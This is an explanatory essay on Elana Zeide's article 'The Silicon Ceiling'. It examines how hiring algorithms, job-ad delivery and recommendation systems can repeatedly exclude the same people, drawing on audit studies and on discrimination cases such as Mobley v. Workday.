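# Elana Zeide's "The Silicon Ceiling" on AI hiring and unseen barriers to opportunity

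## The article and its argument

Elana Zeide's *The Silicon Ceiling* (2023) is a law review article about software that influences who gets jobs and places in education. Zeide argues that the tools used to advertise openings, recommend them, search for candidates and rank applicants tend to favour the same people, and that together they form a barrier, the "Silicon Ceiling", that the people it holds back cannot see. The 34-page article begins on page 403 of volume 91 of the *UMKC Law Review*, the University of Missouri–Kansas City law school's journal. It appeared on SSRN, an online repository for research papers, on 6 January 2023.

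Zeide teaches law at the University of Nebraska and writes about privacy, education and artificial intelligence. She focuses on what her College of Law profile calls the "modern day permanent record", the data that follows a person from school into work.

Zeide has summarized the argument twice, in the article's abstract and in *Automated Human Evaluation and Student Privacy*, a September 2022 episode of the Nebraska law and technology podcast Tech Refactored. The views attributed to her here come from those two summaries.

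### Where the software acts

In their study of hiring software, *Help Wanted*, written for the research and advocacy group Upturn, Rieke and Bogen (2018) describe hiring as a funnel. Rather than a single decision, it is a series of small ones that ends in a job offer, and many of them rule people out. Software can act at almost any stage, including well before anyone has applied.

"The Silicon Ceiling" starts with advertising. An employer that buys an online job advertisement chooses an audience by location, interests or past behaviour. Because advertising space is scarce, Facebook or Google then shows the advertisement to the members of that audience it predicts are most likely to click or apply.

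Job boards such as ZipRecruiter, Indeed and LinkedIn also recommend openings to job seekers and candidates to employers. Rieke and Bogen found in 2018 that when an employer on ZipRecruiter gave an applicant a thumbs-up, the site looked for similar people who had not yet applied and prompted them to do so. The company said this raised the share of applicants who earned a thumbs-up from one in six to one in three. Rieke and Bogen suspected that part of the gain came from the site also withholding the posting from people it rated a poor match.

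Passive recruiting means finding and approaching people who have not applied. LinkedIn gave recruiters a list of its members ranked by their "likelihood of being hired". That measure reflected whether a person seemed open to moving and likely to answer a message, and whether she came from a region, industry or company that the recruiter tended to prefer.

Screening and ranking, which most people picture when they hear of AI in hiring, happen only after someone applies. A tool called Ideal graded résumés from A to D based on the employer's past decisions. Another, Pymetrics, had applicants play short games and automatically rejected those who scored below the employer's threshold. These products change quickly, but AI screening has spread. Charlotte Burrows writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that many American workers now apply for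 jobs through AI screeners. She formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

Zeide calls the companies behind these tools "opportunity brokers". The label covers companies that vet applicants, personalise advertisements, curate recommendations, or find people to recruit or promote. Together, the brokers and their tools make up the "automated opportunity system". "Broker" is a fairly generous word, since it suggests a go-between who serves both sides. LPE Project's *The Algorithmic Capture of Employment and the Tertius Bifrons* uses a harsher term, "the two-faced third", for automated hiring platforms. These platforms look convenient for applicants, but only employers can customise them, and their main use is to cull applicants.

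### What discrimination law looks for

The central American statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers and employment agencies to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, as when an employer throws out applications from women. Disparate impact covers a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group and that the needs of the job do not justify, even without a discriminatory motive. The Supreme Court recognised the theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. Congress added it to the statute through the Civil Rights Act of 1991, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) recounts.

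In a disparate impact case, the worker first shows that a particular practice, such as a test, has an unequal effect. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer's purpose and do less harm.

The usual rule of thumb for how unequal the effect has to be is the four-fifths rule, from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. Under this rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a sign of adverse impact. If an employer hires 30 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants, the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's, which is below the threshold. The guidelines are now in dispute because the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that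 they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that the statute itself has not changed.

All of this assumes that someone applied a practice to a set of applicants, but Zeide argues that much of the exclusion now happens before there are any applicants.

### The argument step by step

Zeide starts from a familiar problem. Developers build predictive tools from records of who applied, whom employers hired and who did well, and those records reflect past inequality. AI can therefore, in Zeide's words, "retrench existing patterns of inequity". Rieke and Bogen describe a résumé-screening company that found its model treated the name Jared and a history of high school lacrosse as strong signs of success. Deleting race and sex from the data does not solve the problem, because other facts are proxies for them. One employer found that the best single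 predictor of how long its staff stayed was distance from work, which also correlated with race.

Zeide argues that an applicant ranked low by one employer's biased hiring tool will tend to rank low elsewhere too, because a few dominant companies draw on the same data and apply similar criteria. In the Tech Refactored interview, she described the same results recurring across employers, industries and time. This can happen without any employer intending it. Rieke and Bogen warned that if one recruiter keeps clicking on the profiles of male software engineers, a matching platform may start showing more men to other recruiters with similar jobs to fill, and showing more of those jobs to men.

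That recurrence is not guaranteed, however. Some vendors, including Pymetrics, built a separate model for each employer and position, so two customers of the same vendor could get quite different rankings. Researchers have since tried to measure how often the same people lose out everywhere.

The volume of applications pushes both employers and applicants towards safe choices. Applicants can now send many applications at once, so employers and colleges need some way to narrow the pool. One filter Zeide mentions is how long a person has been out of the workforce. Employers also want to hire quickly. Rieke and Bogen put the typical time to fill an American post at six weeks and the cost at roughly $4,000. Zeide adds that companies usually judge hiring tools by how fast they fill a role, not by how long the recruit stays or whether she advances. Employers therefore choose the candidates with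 the highest predicted chance of success. Job seekers choose openings in much the same way, and Zeide argues that this makes outcomes less diverse over time.

Gus Hurwitz, the podcast's host, raised the economist's objection. If every company overlooks the same capable people, a rival should hire them, perhaps at lower wages, and the pattern should correct itself. Zeide granted that the incentive exists but answered that employers do not know whom they are missing. They are told that the list shows the most talented people, and they cannot compare their recruits with people they never saw. This is a persuasive explanation of why employers do not act. It explains less well why no vendor specializes in finding the people other vendors rank low, particularly since Zeide also thought that reprogramming the tools to surface them might not be very hard. She suggested that employers may not want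 the extra effort and risk.

The most important point for lawyers is that advertising, recommendation and passive recruiting shape the pool of candidates well before any formal decision. In Zeide's phrase, the system therefore "precludes, rather than denies" access to opportunity. A woman who never saw the advertisement did not apply, so there is no application or dated rejection to point to, and she is not counted under the four-fifths rule. Suppose a platform shows an advertisement to 900 men and 100 women, all of them apply, and the employer hires one in ten of each. The selection rates are identical, so the hiring passes the rule even though nine in ten of the new staff are men.

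Job seekers' own behaviour makes the effect even harder to spot. Rieke and Bogen imagined an experienced woman who doubts that she is ready for senior posts and clicks on junior ones; the site then shows her more junior posts, until she sees few others. Another woman might click on management jobs every time and still see fewer of them than a comparable man, because women whom the software treats as similar to her clicked on lower-level jobs. From outside, both cases look like the woman's own preference. Zeide told Tech Refactored that the law offers no protection at this point, since users make the decisions themselves. That claim is too broad for advertising, because Title VII covers job advertisements, and Rieke and Bogen note that courts have found that an advertising campaign can trigger disparate impact liability.

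Finally, most of the people affected will not know the details of the decisions, who made them, or even that anyone evaluated them. This hinders enforcement in the United States, which relies largely on complaints. The EEOC does not typically investigate until an individual files one. The employer knows little more, since it sees only the list. Zeide calls the people at the bottom of these lists an "invisible underclass". They may be seeing less lucrative openings than others with similar qualifications, and they have no easy way to find out.

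### A list of a thousand names

In the interview, Zeide said that the first and the thousandth candidate on a ranked list may not differ much, and that a recruiter is unlikely to read down to the thousandth. In an invented example, a tool ranks 1,000 candidates by their predicted chance of doing a job well, and the predictions fall evenly from 81% for the top candidate to 80% for the bottom one. The recruiter has time for 50 profiles and reads the first 50, leaving the other 950 unread.

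The order of the list hardly matters to the employer. If the predictions are right, 50 hires from the top would produce about 40.5 good employees on average, and 50 hires drawn at random from the other 950 would produce about 40.2. But the order matters a great deal to the candidates, because the recruiter looks only at the first 50. A career break that lowers the prediction by only a tenth of a percentage point would move the best candidate from 1st place to 100th, too low for the recruiter to see.

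If 20 employers search the same 1,000 people using the same ranking, their recruiters all read the same 50 profiles and nobody reads the other 950. If each employer's tool instead put these near-equal candidates in its own random order, at least one recruiter would read about 640 of the 1,000 profiles. Each employer still reads 50 profiles and behaves no worse in either case, so the difference comes only from how far the rankings agree. Actual labour markets presumably lie between these extremes, and Zeide's argument is stronger the closer they are to full agreement.

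Rieke and Bogen observed that numerical "fit" scores can make candidates look substantially different when they differ little or not at all, so a recruiter has little reason to suspect that the candidate ranked 51st is as good as the one ranked 50th.

### Biased scores, black boxes and glass

Critics of hiring software mostly ask for fairer scores or more openness. To make scores fairer, developers would find and remove bias against protected groups. Openness would let outsiders inspect the workings of a "black box" algorithm, which are now hidden from them. Zeide considers both tremendously important, but says they leave out the structure of the system in which the algorithms operate. The invented list supports her point, because even if the developer removed every trace of race and sex from the scores and published the formula, the same 20 employers would still not read the applications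 of 950 people.

This contrast is easy to exaggerate, though. By 2018 LinkedIn had begun to re-rank its search results so that each page held the same proportion of women as the whole pool of matching candidates. This remedy for bias also changes who gets seen, although it could still put the same women on the first page every time, and it does nothing for a man with a long career break. Similarly, an openness rule that made companies tell people about an evaluation would remove some of the invisibility even if the formula stayed secret.

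The article's name plays on the glass ceiling, which Reiners, in *What Is the Glass Ceiling?*, describes as an invisible barrier, based on bias rather than official corporate policy, that keeps women and other marginalised groups from the higher levels of professional success. Zeide compares the two ceilings as problems for regulation. Legal regimes that examine discrete decisions and remedy them afterwards work poorly against either barrier, because there may be no single decision to examine. But a woman under the glass ceiling can usually see the post above her and who gets it, while someone under the Silicon Ceiling may never learn that the post existed. The Silicon Ceiling also affects a different group of people, whoever the algorithms currently disfavour, and this group only partly overlaps with those that discrimination law protects. Matwyshyn (2003), in *Silicon Ceilings*, had already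 used the phrase for the gender gap among information technology professionals.

### What others had already argued

Much of this had been published before 2023. *Help Wanted* had already pointed out that rankings can exaggerate small differences, and warned that placing someone several pages deep in search results could have much the same effect as hiding them. Rieke and Bogen also noted that many job seekers may not realise that software has judged them.

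The closest forerunner is Pauline Kim's *Manipulating Opportunity* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2020). Kim cited surveys in which between 84% and 93% of recruiters looked for employees online, and argued that the technology companies between employers and workers had come to control who hears about a job. Men and women, and people of different races, still tend to work in different occupations in the United States, so an algorithm that predicts from past behaviour is likely to steer news of openings along the same lines. Kim's main example was Facebook, which agreed in a 2019 settlement to bar the use of sensitive demographic traits to target job advertisements. The settlement did not cover the delivery algorithm, which picks who in the target audience sees an advertisement, so an employer that wants to reach a diverse audience may still fail to do so.

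Kim also saw the legal difficulty that Zeide would later describe. A law focused on employers' conduct will not cover a platform that screens people out before they deal with an employer. Kim thought the platforms themselves could be liable under Title VII, but that lawsuits were a weak remedy because the people affected would struggle to identify the harm and prove who caused it. Kim preferred regulatory oversight of the algorithms.

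Kim had asked how intermediaries reproduce segregation by race and sex in the labour market. Zeide mainly adds the question of how harm accumulates when many tools, in education as well as hiring, rate a person the same way year after year. In her account, this harm can occur even if no single tool is badly biased and the person does not belong to a protected group. This is a bolder claim than Kim's, and it depends on the tools on the market giving consistent ratings, but neither the abstract nor the interview offers data showing that they do.

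## Whether shared hiring tools shut out the same people

Hurwitz objected that a rival should hire the capable people whom other companies overlook. On Tech Refactored, Hurwitz suggested a job search platform that would set aside the obviously good and obviously bad candidates and focus on those in between. Zeide doubted that employers would take the risk, and thought that most won't even take on someone with no rating.

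Zeide's more important point in reply was that employers never learn how the people they overlook would have performed, and intermediaries often know no more than employers do. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, which searches for candidates on a commercial platform. Nobody recorded whom the platform left out of its results, and the agency did not systematically find out what happened after it sent an employer a shortlist. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports that Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, does not know whether employers hire the people its recruiters contact.

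### What competition can correct

Economic theory partly supports Hurwitz's objection. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend algorithmic monoculture, the reliance of many employers on the same algorithm or vendor. They discuss a 2021 model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which two firms each choose between their own tool and a shared tool that is more accurate than either. Each firm does better with the shared tool, whatever the other does. Yet the two people they hire can be better on average if both firms use their own tools, because two independent judgements contain more information than one. Firms acting in their own interest can therefore settle on a shared tool that overlooks good candidates.

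Hedden and Raghavan answer that the damage has a limit. Kleinberg and others later found that the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one firms reach by pursuing their own interests, and the gap is usually much smaller. But this limit applies to the quality of the people hired, so it does little for anyone whom all the tools overlook.

The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is close to Zeide's. If the first few recruiters happen to scroll past a profile, a platform may treat this as a sign of low quality and stop showing the profile, and then the platform will never detect its mistake. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates by employers who always chose whoever looked best on the evidence so far. Employers who started with separate information hired better people than employers who all started with the same information.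 A shared tool did better still when it pooled all the separate employers' information, though Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone could build such a tool in practice.

An employer can find out whom its tool is missing. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study by Li and colleagues that used interview and hiring data from a Fortune 500 company to compare ways of choosing candidates. A method that gave extra credit to people whose prospects were uncertain picked a more diverse group than methods that took the highest predictions. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026) for Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, Sarah Bana, an economist who studies hiring software, suggested the simpler approach of letting a random subset of applicants through the first stage and seeing how they do. Both approaches require spending time on people the tool ranks low, which a manager who has to fill posts quickly has little reason to do.

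### Ten applications to one vendor

An employer sees only its own applicants, so it cannot tell whether the people it rejected were also rejected elsewhere, but a vendor that screens for many employers can. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from Pymetrics, the vendor of game-based tests, which could not veto the findings. The data cover almost 4.2 million applications by about 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

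Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, Pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat the lack of a recommendation as a rejection because the average position drew about 2,400 applications, too many for anyone to read. They did not see the employers' later decisions.

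Pymetrics kept each person's game results and reused them for any other application within 330 days. One bad session could therefore count against someone at every Pymetrics client for most of a year, a small example of the permanent record Zeide writes about. The models mostly differed between employers. Only 42 were used by more than one company, and very few people applied to two companies that shared a model. Any pattern of repeated rejection therefore had to come mainly from different models rejecting the same people based on the same game results.

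Some people will be rejected from every position they apply to through bad luck alone, so Bommasani and colleagues needed to know how often to expect this outcome, called systemic rejection. Suppose every position rejects half its applicants and someone applies to ten. The chance of ten rejections is about 0.1% (0.5 to the tenth power) if the decisions are independent, like coin tosses, but 50% if they are always identical. The researchers used each position's actual rejection rate to calculate how common systemic rejection would be if decisions were independent, then compared that with the observed rate.

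Systemic rejection was more common than independence predicts at every number of applications. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the average rate, that figure would have been about 3%. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models recommended rejection every time for 4%. The 4% figure appears in the paper's abstract, but it represents only about 21 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions. Those 522 may also be unusual, because people who find a job tend to stop applying. The four-application figure is better evidence because it covers nearly 36,000 people.

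A simulation avoids the problem of who keeps applying. The researchers drew 1,000 applicants at random, and Pymetrics ran its models on their stored results, producing usable outcomes for 939 people and 495 models. Every person was recommended by at least 52 models. The researchers then limited each person to jobs they might plausibly have wanted, based on what other applicants to the same jobs had also applied for. With that limit, people needed 25 applications to bring the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

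This is the most direct evidence so far for the recurrence that Zeide described, and it suggests how strong the effect is. Within this one vendor's models, a disfavoured applicant could get past the barrier by applying much more widely, if she knew that she needed to.

Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of how good the applicants were, so they cannot tell whether the models were wrong about these people. Suppose that half of all applicants suit a kind of work and fail 20% of screenings for it, while the other half suit it less and fail 80%. The average rejection rate is still 50%, but about 5.4% of people who apply to ten positions will now fail everywhere, even if each model judges everyone correctly. Hurwitz's objection depends on whether the models were wrong, since a rival gains only by hiring people whom the tools misjudge.

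The researchers compared their Pymetrics results with an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Systemic rejection in that experiment was close to what independent decisions would produce, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess at Pymetrics may be distinctive to centralised algorithmic screening. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters designed their applications to be equally appealing, which left employers with little to agree about. Real applicants differ, and human recruiters might well reject the same ones too.

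The study also found racial disparities that did not appear in the vendor's overall figures. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. When Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, they found that 25.87% of applications from Black applicants went to positions with an adverse impact on Black applicants. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants was 14.74%. Many of these applications were still recommended. If the models at those positions had recommended every group at the highest group's rate, Black applicants would have received 11,513 more recommendations and Asian applicants 29,320 more.

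Pooling hides this because gains in one place offset losses in another. Bana gave Smith the example of a model that selects too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model, and its games did not collect names or race. Bana guessed that the way people play acts as a proxy for race, but the study offers no causal evidence. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so the researchers expect they undercounted the disparities.

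### The same number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan deny that a shared tool leaves more people out of work. In their model, employers hire entirely by algorithm and take turns, each choosing the highest-ranked person still available. If they share a ranking, the second employer hires the first employer's runner-up. If the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people are left jobless whether or not the employers share a ranking.

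Their smallest example has three candidates and two employers with one job each, so one candidate always misses out. If both employers use the same ranking, candidate C comes last and misses out in two of the six possible orders. If each employer has its own ranking, C misses out in 12 of the 36 possible combinations, which is the same one-in-three chance.

The model shows that the invented list of 1,000 candidates, where 20 recruiters all read the same 50 profiles, leaves out the number of posts to fill. If the recruiters have 100 posts to fill between them, they will run out of people and have to read further. The model also casts doubt on the emphasis on passing the first screen. Hedden and Raghavan argue that reaching a human reader does a candidate little good unless it changes who gets the job, and the Pymetrics study counted only recommendations, so it does not show who was hired.

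They then consider whether a shared tool would leave the same people jobless year after year. They reply that any decent algorithm responds to things that change, such as recent job performance and new credentials. Separate rankings can also keep shutting out the same person. Suppose one employer ranks three candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A. A and C get the jobs. If both rankings reverse the following year, A and C get the jobs again and B is still out of work.

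This is a good answer to the claim that shared tools shut out more people, but a less complete answer to Zeide, who is concerned with the same people losing repeatedly without knowing it. A person can show recent job performance only if she has had a job. Zeide says some tools also filter out people who have been out of the workforce for too long, and with those tools an early run of rejections makes later ones more likely. The exclusion argument is also only about whether people have jobs, but many in Zeide's "invisible underclass" may be employed and seeing worse openings than they could get. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that real candidates do not apply to every firm and that firms do not all advertise at once.

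### Who hears about the job

Everyone in the Pymetrics data had applied for a job, so the study cannot show whom advertising, recommendations and passive recruiting had already left out. That earlier stage matters most to Zeide's legal argument. The study also cannot show whether people whom Pymetrics rejected also rank low on LinkedIn or with a résumé screener. Research on the earlier stages mostly examines one platform at a time and compares groups, usually women and men, without following individuals across platforms.

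There is strong evidence that advertising delivery is skewed. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a study of a campaign for small-business owners, lists causes including the platform's predictions of who will find an advertisement relevant, competition between advertisers, and differences in how readily groups respond to advertising. Competition alone can be enough. Lambrecht and Tucker found that advertisements for science and technology careers, which the advertiser had meant to be neutral, reached more men because women were more expensive to reach. Zeide's argument begins with biased records, but advertising can exclude people even without them.

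After a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department over housing advertisements, Facebook's owner, Meta, built a system that adjusts the bids for an advertisement so that its audience is closer, by sex and estimated race, to the people eligible to see it. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job advertisements. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested it in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* by running an advertisement for a hair product that they expected Facebook to show disproportionately to Black women. Without the correction, 60–65% of its showings went to Black users. When the researchers labelled it as a housing advertisement, the share fell to 43–44%, close to their estimate of the Black share of eligible users. With an employment or credit label, it was still 55–60%.

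The correction seems to have done little for jobs, although the researchers ran each version on only three audiences and did not use a real job advertisement. A platform can equalise groups' shares by telling fewer people about an opportunity. Across 36 paired tests of various advertisements, the housing version cut the number of people reached by almost 10% on average, and in four of the six comparisons using the hair product, fewer people in both groups saw the advertisement.

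Two European rights bodies have also found against Facebook over how it delivers job advertisements. The Dutch body decided in February 2025 that Facebook had mainly shown women advertisements for "typically female professions", as Dotto reported for CNN. The French body found indirect sex discrimination that October, but Meta disputes the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

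Job recommendations show much smaller differences, at least in China. Zhang and Kuhn's *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems* (2025) audited the country's four largest job boards by comparing the jobs recommended to men and women with identical profiles. The paper's 2024 version reports that the jobs recommended to women paid 0.2% less and asked for 0.9% less experience. The ads for those jobs also used slightly more stereotypically female language, such as requests for patience or beauty.

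The gaps arose mainly because the sites matched the wording of advertisements to the sex stated on a new résumé. Job seekers' actions and recruiters' reactions contributed relatively little. This is evidence against a strong version of the loop that Rieke and Bogen imagined, in which a site shows a woman ever more junior posts because of her hesitant clicks. The audit isolated the effect of sex, so it does not rule out larger gaps between people who differ in other ways, such as having a long career break.

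Kaya and Bogers's Danish study of passive recruiting shows how few people a recruiter considers. Jobindex holds more than 180,000 CVs, and its recruiters viewed about 106 for each job and contacted about 23 candidates. Since 2023, software has offered them a list of 100 candidates before they start searching. Kaya and Bogers compared women's chance of selection with men's across 58,765 jobs, with a ratio of 1 meaning equal chances. The ratio would have been 0.70 if recruiters had just contacted the names at the top of the software's list. It was 0.81 when they skipped the list and searched for themselves, and 0.85 when they checked the list and then searched.

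The recruiters chose when to use the list, so the jobs in each group may have differed. The ratios also cover everyone in the database, qualified or not, so they partly reflect the mix of jobs on offer. Kaya also works for Jobindex. Even so, the result supports Zeide's suspicion of relying on a single list, since women did worst when candidates could reach a recruiter only through the software's ranking.

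People who appear in none of these systems are even harder to study, because researchers have to look for them in outside statistics. Galdón-Clavell compared Barcelona Activa's candidates with the city's labour force, 15.6% of which was aged 55 or over. About 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies over five years included nobody of that age. The service had either failed to reach older workers or excluded them, but it is impossible to tell which from the comparison alone.

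## Whether discrimination law can reach the barrier

An American lawyer would have little on which to base a discrimination claim for the older workers missing from Barcelona Activa's records. No employer turned them down, and they probably could not say which vacancies they missed. In Zeide's view, laws built around discrete decisions and after-the-fact remedies fail these people, and so do guarantees of fair scores and fair procedures. Zeide also told Tech Refactored that the law does not protect job seekers' own choices among the results they see.

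### An advertisement that passes the test

Suppose 2,000 men and 2,000 women in a city are qualified for a job. An employer buys an online advertisement without restricting its audience by sex, but the platform shows it to 1,000 of the men and 200 of the women.

| Stage | Men | Women | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the advertisement | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 20% |
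| Applied after seeing it | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 100% |
| Got the job after applying | 10 of 100 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 100% |
| Got the job, out of everyone qualified | 10 of 2,000 (0.5%) | 2 of 2,000 (0.1%) | 20% |

The hiring passes the four-fifths rule, which compares selection rates only among applicants, even though a qualified woman was one-fifth as likely as a qualified man to be hired. The whole gap arose when the platform chose its audience, and the employer has no record of that choice. Pauline Kim's *Manipulating Opportunity* treats "who is an applicant?" as a critical question for employers' liability that platforms make harder to answer.

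A worker can try to challenge the delivery of the advertisement separately. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that workers can challenge a discriminatory part of a selection process even if the overall result is balanced. But the workers in *Teal* knew they had failed a written examination, while the 1,800 women in the example do not know that any selection took place.

Suppose the platform shows the advertisement to 1,000 men and 1,000 women, but puts it at the top of the men's lists and on the third page of the women's. Again 100 men and 20 women apply, and the employer hires 10 of the men and 2 of the women. This time the gap appears between being shown the advertisement and applying, so it looks as if the women were not interested. Zeide's remark about job seekers' own choices is most persuasive here, because the employer can truthfully say that the opening was available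 to everyone.

Hinkle (2019), in *Employment Discrimination in the Digital Age*, points out that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), like Title VII, forbids discrimination in job advertising, although it is unclear how either law applies to predictive tools. Title VII's advertising clause forbids notices that indicate a preference for one sex or race, which applies more clearly to a newspaper column headed "Help wanted: male" than to a neutral notice that software happens to show mostly to men. Passive recruiting, in which employers seek out people who have not applied, may be even harder for the law to reach. Morgan, an employment lawyer at Paul Hastings, told Bloomberg Law that an algorithm used this way presumably does not have to meet the federal guidelines' requirement to prove a selection tool job-related.

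### Whether algorithms make discrimination easier to prove

Yunsieg Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that, contrary to what critics of hiring software think, disparate impact law suits algorithms better than it suits the human managers it was designed for.

Their argument relies on three properties of algorithms. An algorithm is consistent, since it applies the same criteria to everyone, while a manager may judge two identical résumés differently at different times of day. It is replicable, so an expert can run it again with one input changed. It is also "flat", meaning it is a single process rather than a mixture of stated criteria, office culture, mood and unconscious bias. A court can compare the model's inputs with its outputs, so it does not need to understand how the model works internally.

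These properties matter because a plaintiff must identify a particular employment practice that causes the disparity. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women could not proceed as a class because thousands of managers had each made decisions in their own way. A screening algorithm is easier to identify, and it also makes the later steps easier for the plaintiff. The employer must explain why the model needs these features with these weights, which is hard if its own engineers cannot interpret the model. The plaintiff can propose a specific alternative, such as removing a feature that correlates with race, and an expert can measure how much that changes the disparity.

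Kim and Eisler acknowledge that no wave of successful cases has followed, and they blame a lack of information. Like Zeide, they point out that applicants often do not know that an algorithm assessed them. Those who do know see only their own result, and proving a disparity requires results for whole groups. They disagree with Zeide mainly over whether the law itself needs to change or better ways of detecting discrimination would be enough.

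Their case only partly carries over to the period before anyone applies. Outsiders can test delivery and recommendations, as Imana and colleagues did with Meta's advertisements and Zhang and Kuhn did with Chinese job boards. But advertising delivery is less "flat" than a screening test, because it also depends on rivals' bids and users' responses, and the same advertisement could reach different people next week. One of Kim and Eisler's proposals would require employers to report the outcomes of algorithmic decisions by protected group. In the first version of the example, the employer would report 10% for men and 10% for women, and the gap would be visible only if the platform reported who saw the advertisement.

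Kim and Eisler also limit their argument to disparities between protected groups. They leave out harm from many systems converging on the same results, and in separate work they argue that existing discrimination law is poorly suited to detecting it. So their argument doesn't cover the man with a long career break whom every tool ranks low, and they seem to agree with Zeide on that part of the problem.

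### Facebook's advertisements

The challenges to Facebook come closest to the kind of exclusion Zeide describes. Several lawsuits alleged that employers and landlords could use the company's targeting tools to exclude people by race, gender or age. The 2019 settlement would not have changed anything in the example above, because the employer set no restriction and the delivery algorithm chose the audience.

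The Justice Department challenged Meta's ad delivery system in *United States v. Meta Platforms*, which it settled in June 2022. The department called it its first case challenging algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, a trivial sum for a company of its size, but the redesign of its delivery system was much more important. Because the government brought the case, no individual had to prove that she had missed a particular flat.

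This is good evidence that the law can deal with unseen exclusion, but weaker evidence for jobs, since the case concerned only housing. Neither settlement resolved whether skewed delivery of a job advertisement violates Title VII.

Pauline Kim had suggested two ways to hold a platform liable under that statute. A court could treat the platform as an employment agency or find that it had interfered with workers' relationships with other companies. Kim also argued that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from some kinds of liability, would not automatically block such claims.

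### Mobley v. Workday

The main test of a vendor's liability is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and every one rejected him. Chang (2026) reports in *Algorithm as Agent* that the rejections often came within minutes. In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers.

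In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue. Title VII applies to an employer's "agent" as well as the employer, and Lin found it plausible that Workday was an agent, because its software recommended some candidates and rejected others rather than just applying the employers' criteria. By contrast, the maker of a spreadsheet would not become an agent because an employer used it to filter out everyone over forty.

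Lin rejected a different theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). That reasoning could help people excluded earlier in the process. A job board that searches for candidates and prompts them to apply does recruit, so the theory may fit ZipRecruiter or LinkedIn better than Workday.

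The agent theory is harder to apply to advertising than to Workday's software. An agent normally acts under the control of whoever appointed it, but an employer cannot inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang answers that a right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. An employer can switch off Workday's features, audit the results or overrule a rejection. An employer that advertises on Facebook can cancel the campaign, but it cannot see which individuals the platform left out, so it cannot overrule those choices. But Chang distinguishes agents from toolmakers by who really makes the decision, and in advertising delivery the platform clearly does.

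One part of the case does concern people who have not applied for the job. In July 2025 Lin added to the case two features from HiredScore, a company that Workday bought in 2024. One of them, Fetch, searches an employer's past applicants and brings some of them to a recruiter's attention. Someone Fetch passes over receives no rejection, because she did not apply this time. The employer still has a record of her earlier application, but it would have no such record of a person who never saw an advertisement.

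In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action on the age claim, which allowed applicants over forty to learn of the case and join it. More than 15,000 have joined. Kim and Eisler cite this order as proof of their argument because Lin described Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy", which the Wal-Mart plaintiffs lacked.

Workday now disputes that description. On 10 November 2026 it asked Lin to break up the collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says that two different companies built the features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether and how to use them. If Lin agrees, treating hiring software as a single practice could prove almost as hard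 as treating the decisions of Wal-Mart's managers as one. The argument is plausible, since most of the Pymetrics models served only one employer.

Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored or screened the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the lawsuit. The plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Their expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over does not include it. These are a defendant's arguments, and the hearing is not until 9 March 2027. Still, they show how little an applicant can tell from a rejection, even after more than three years of litigation.

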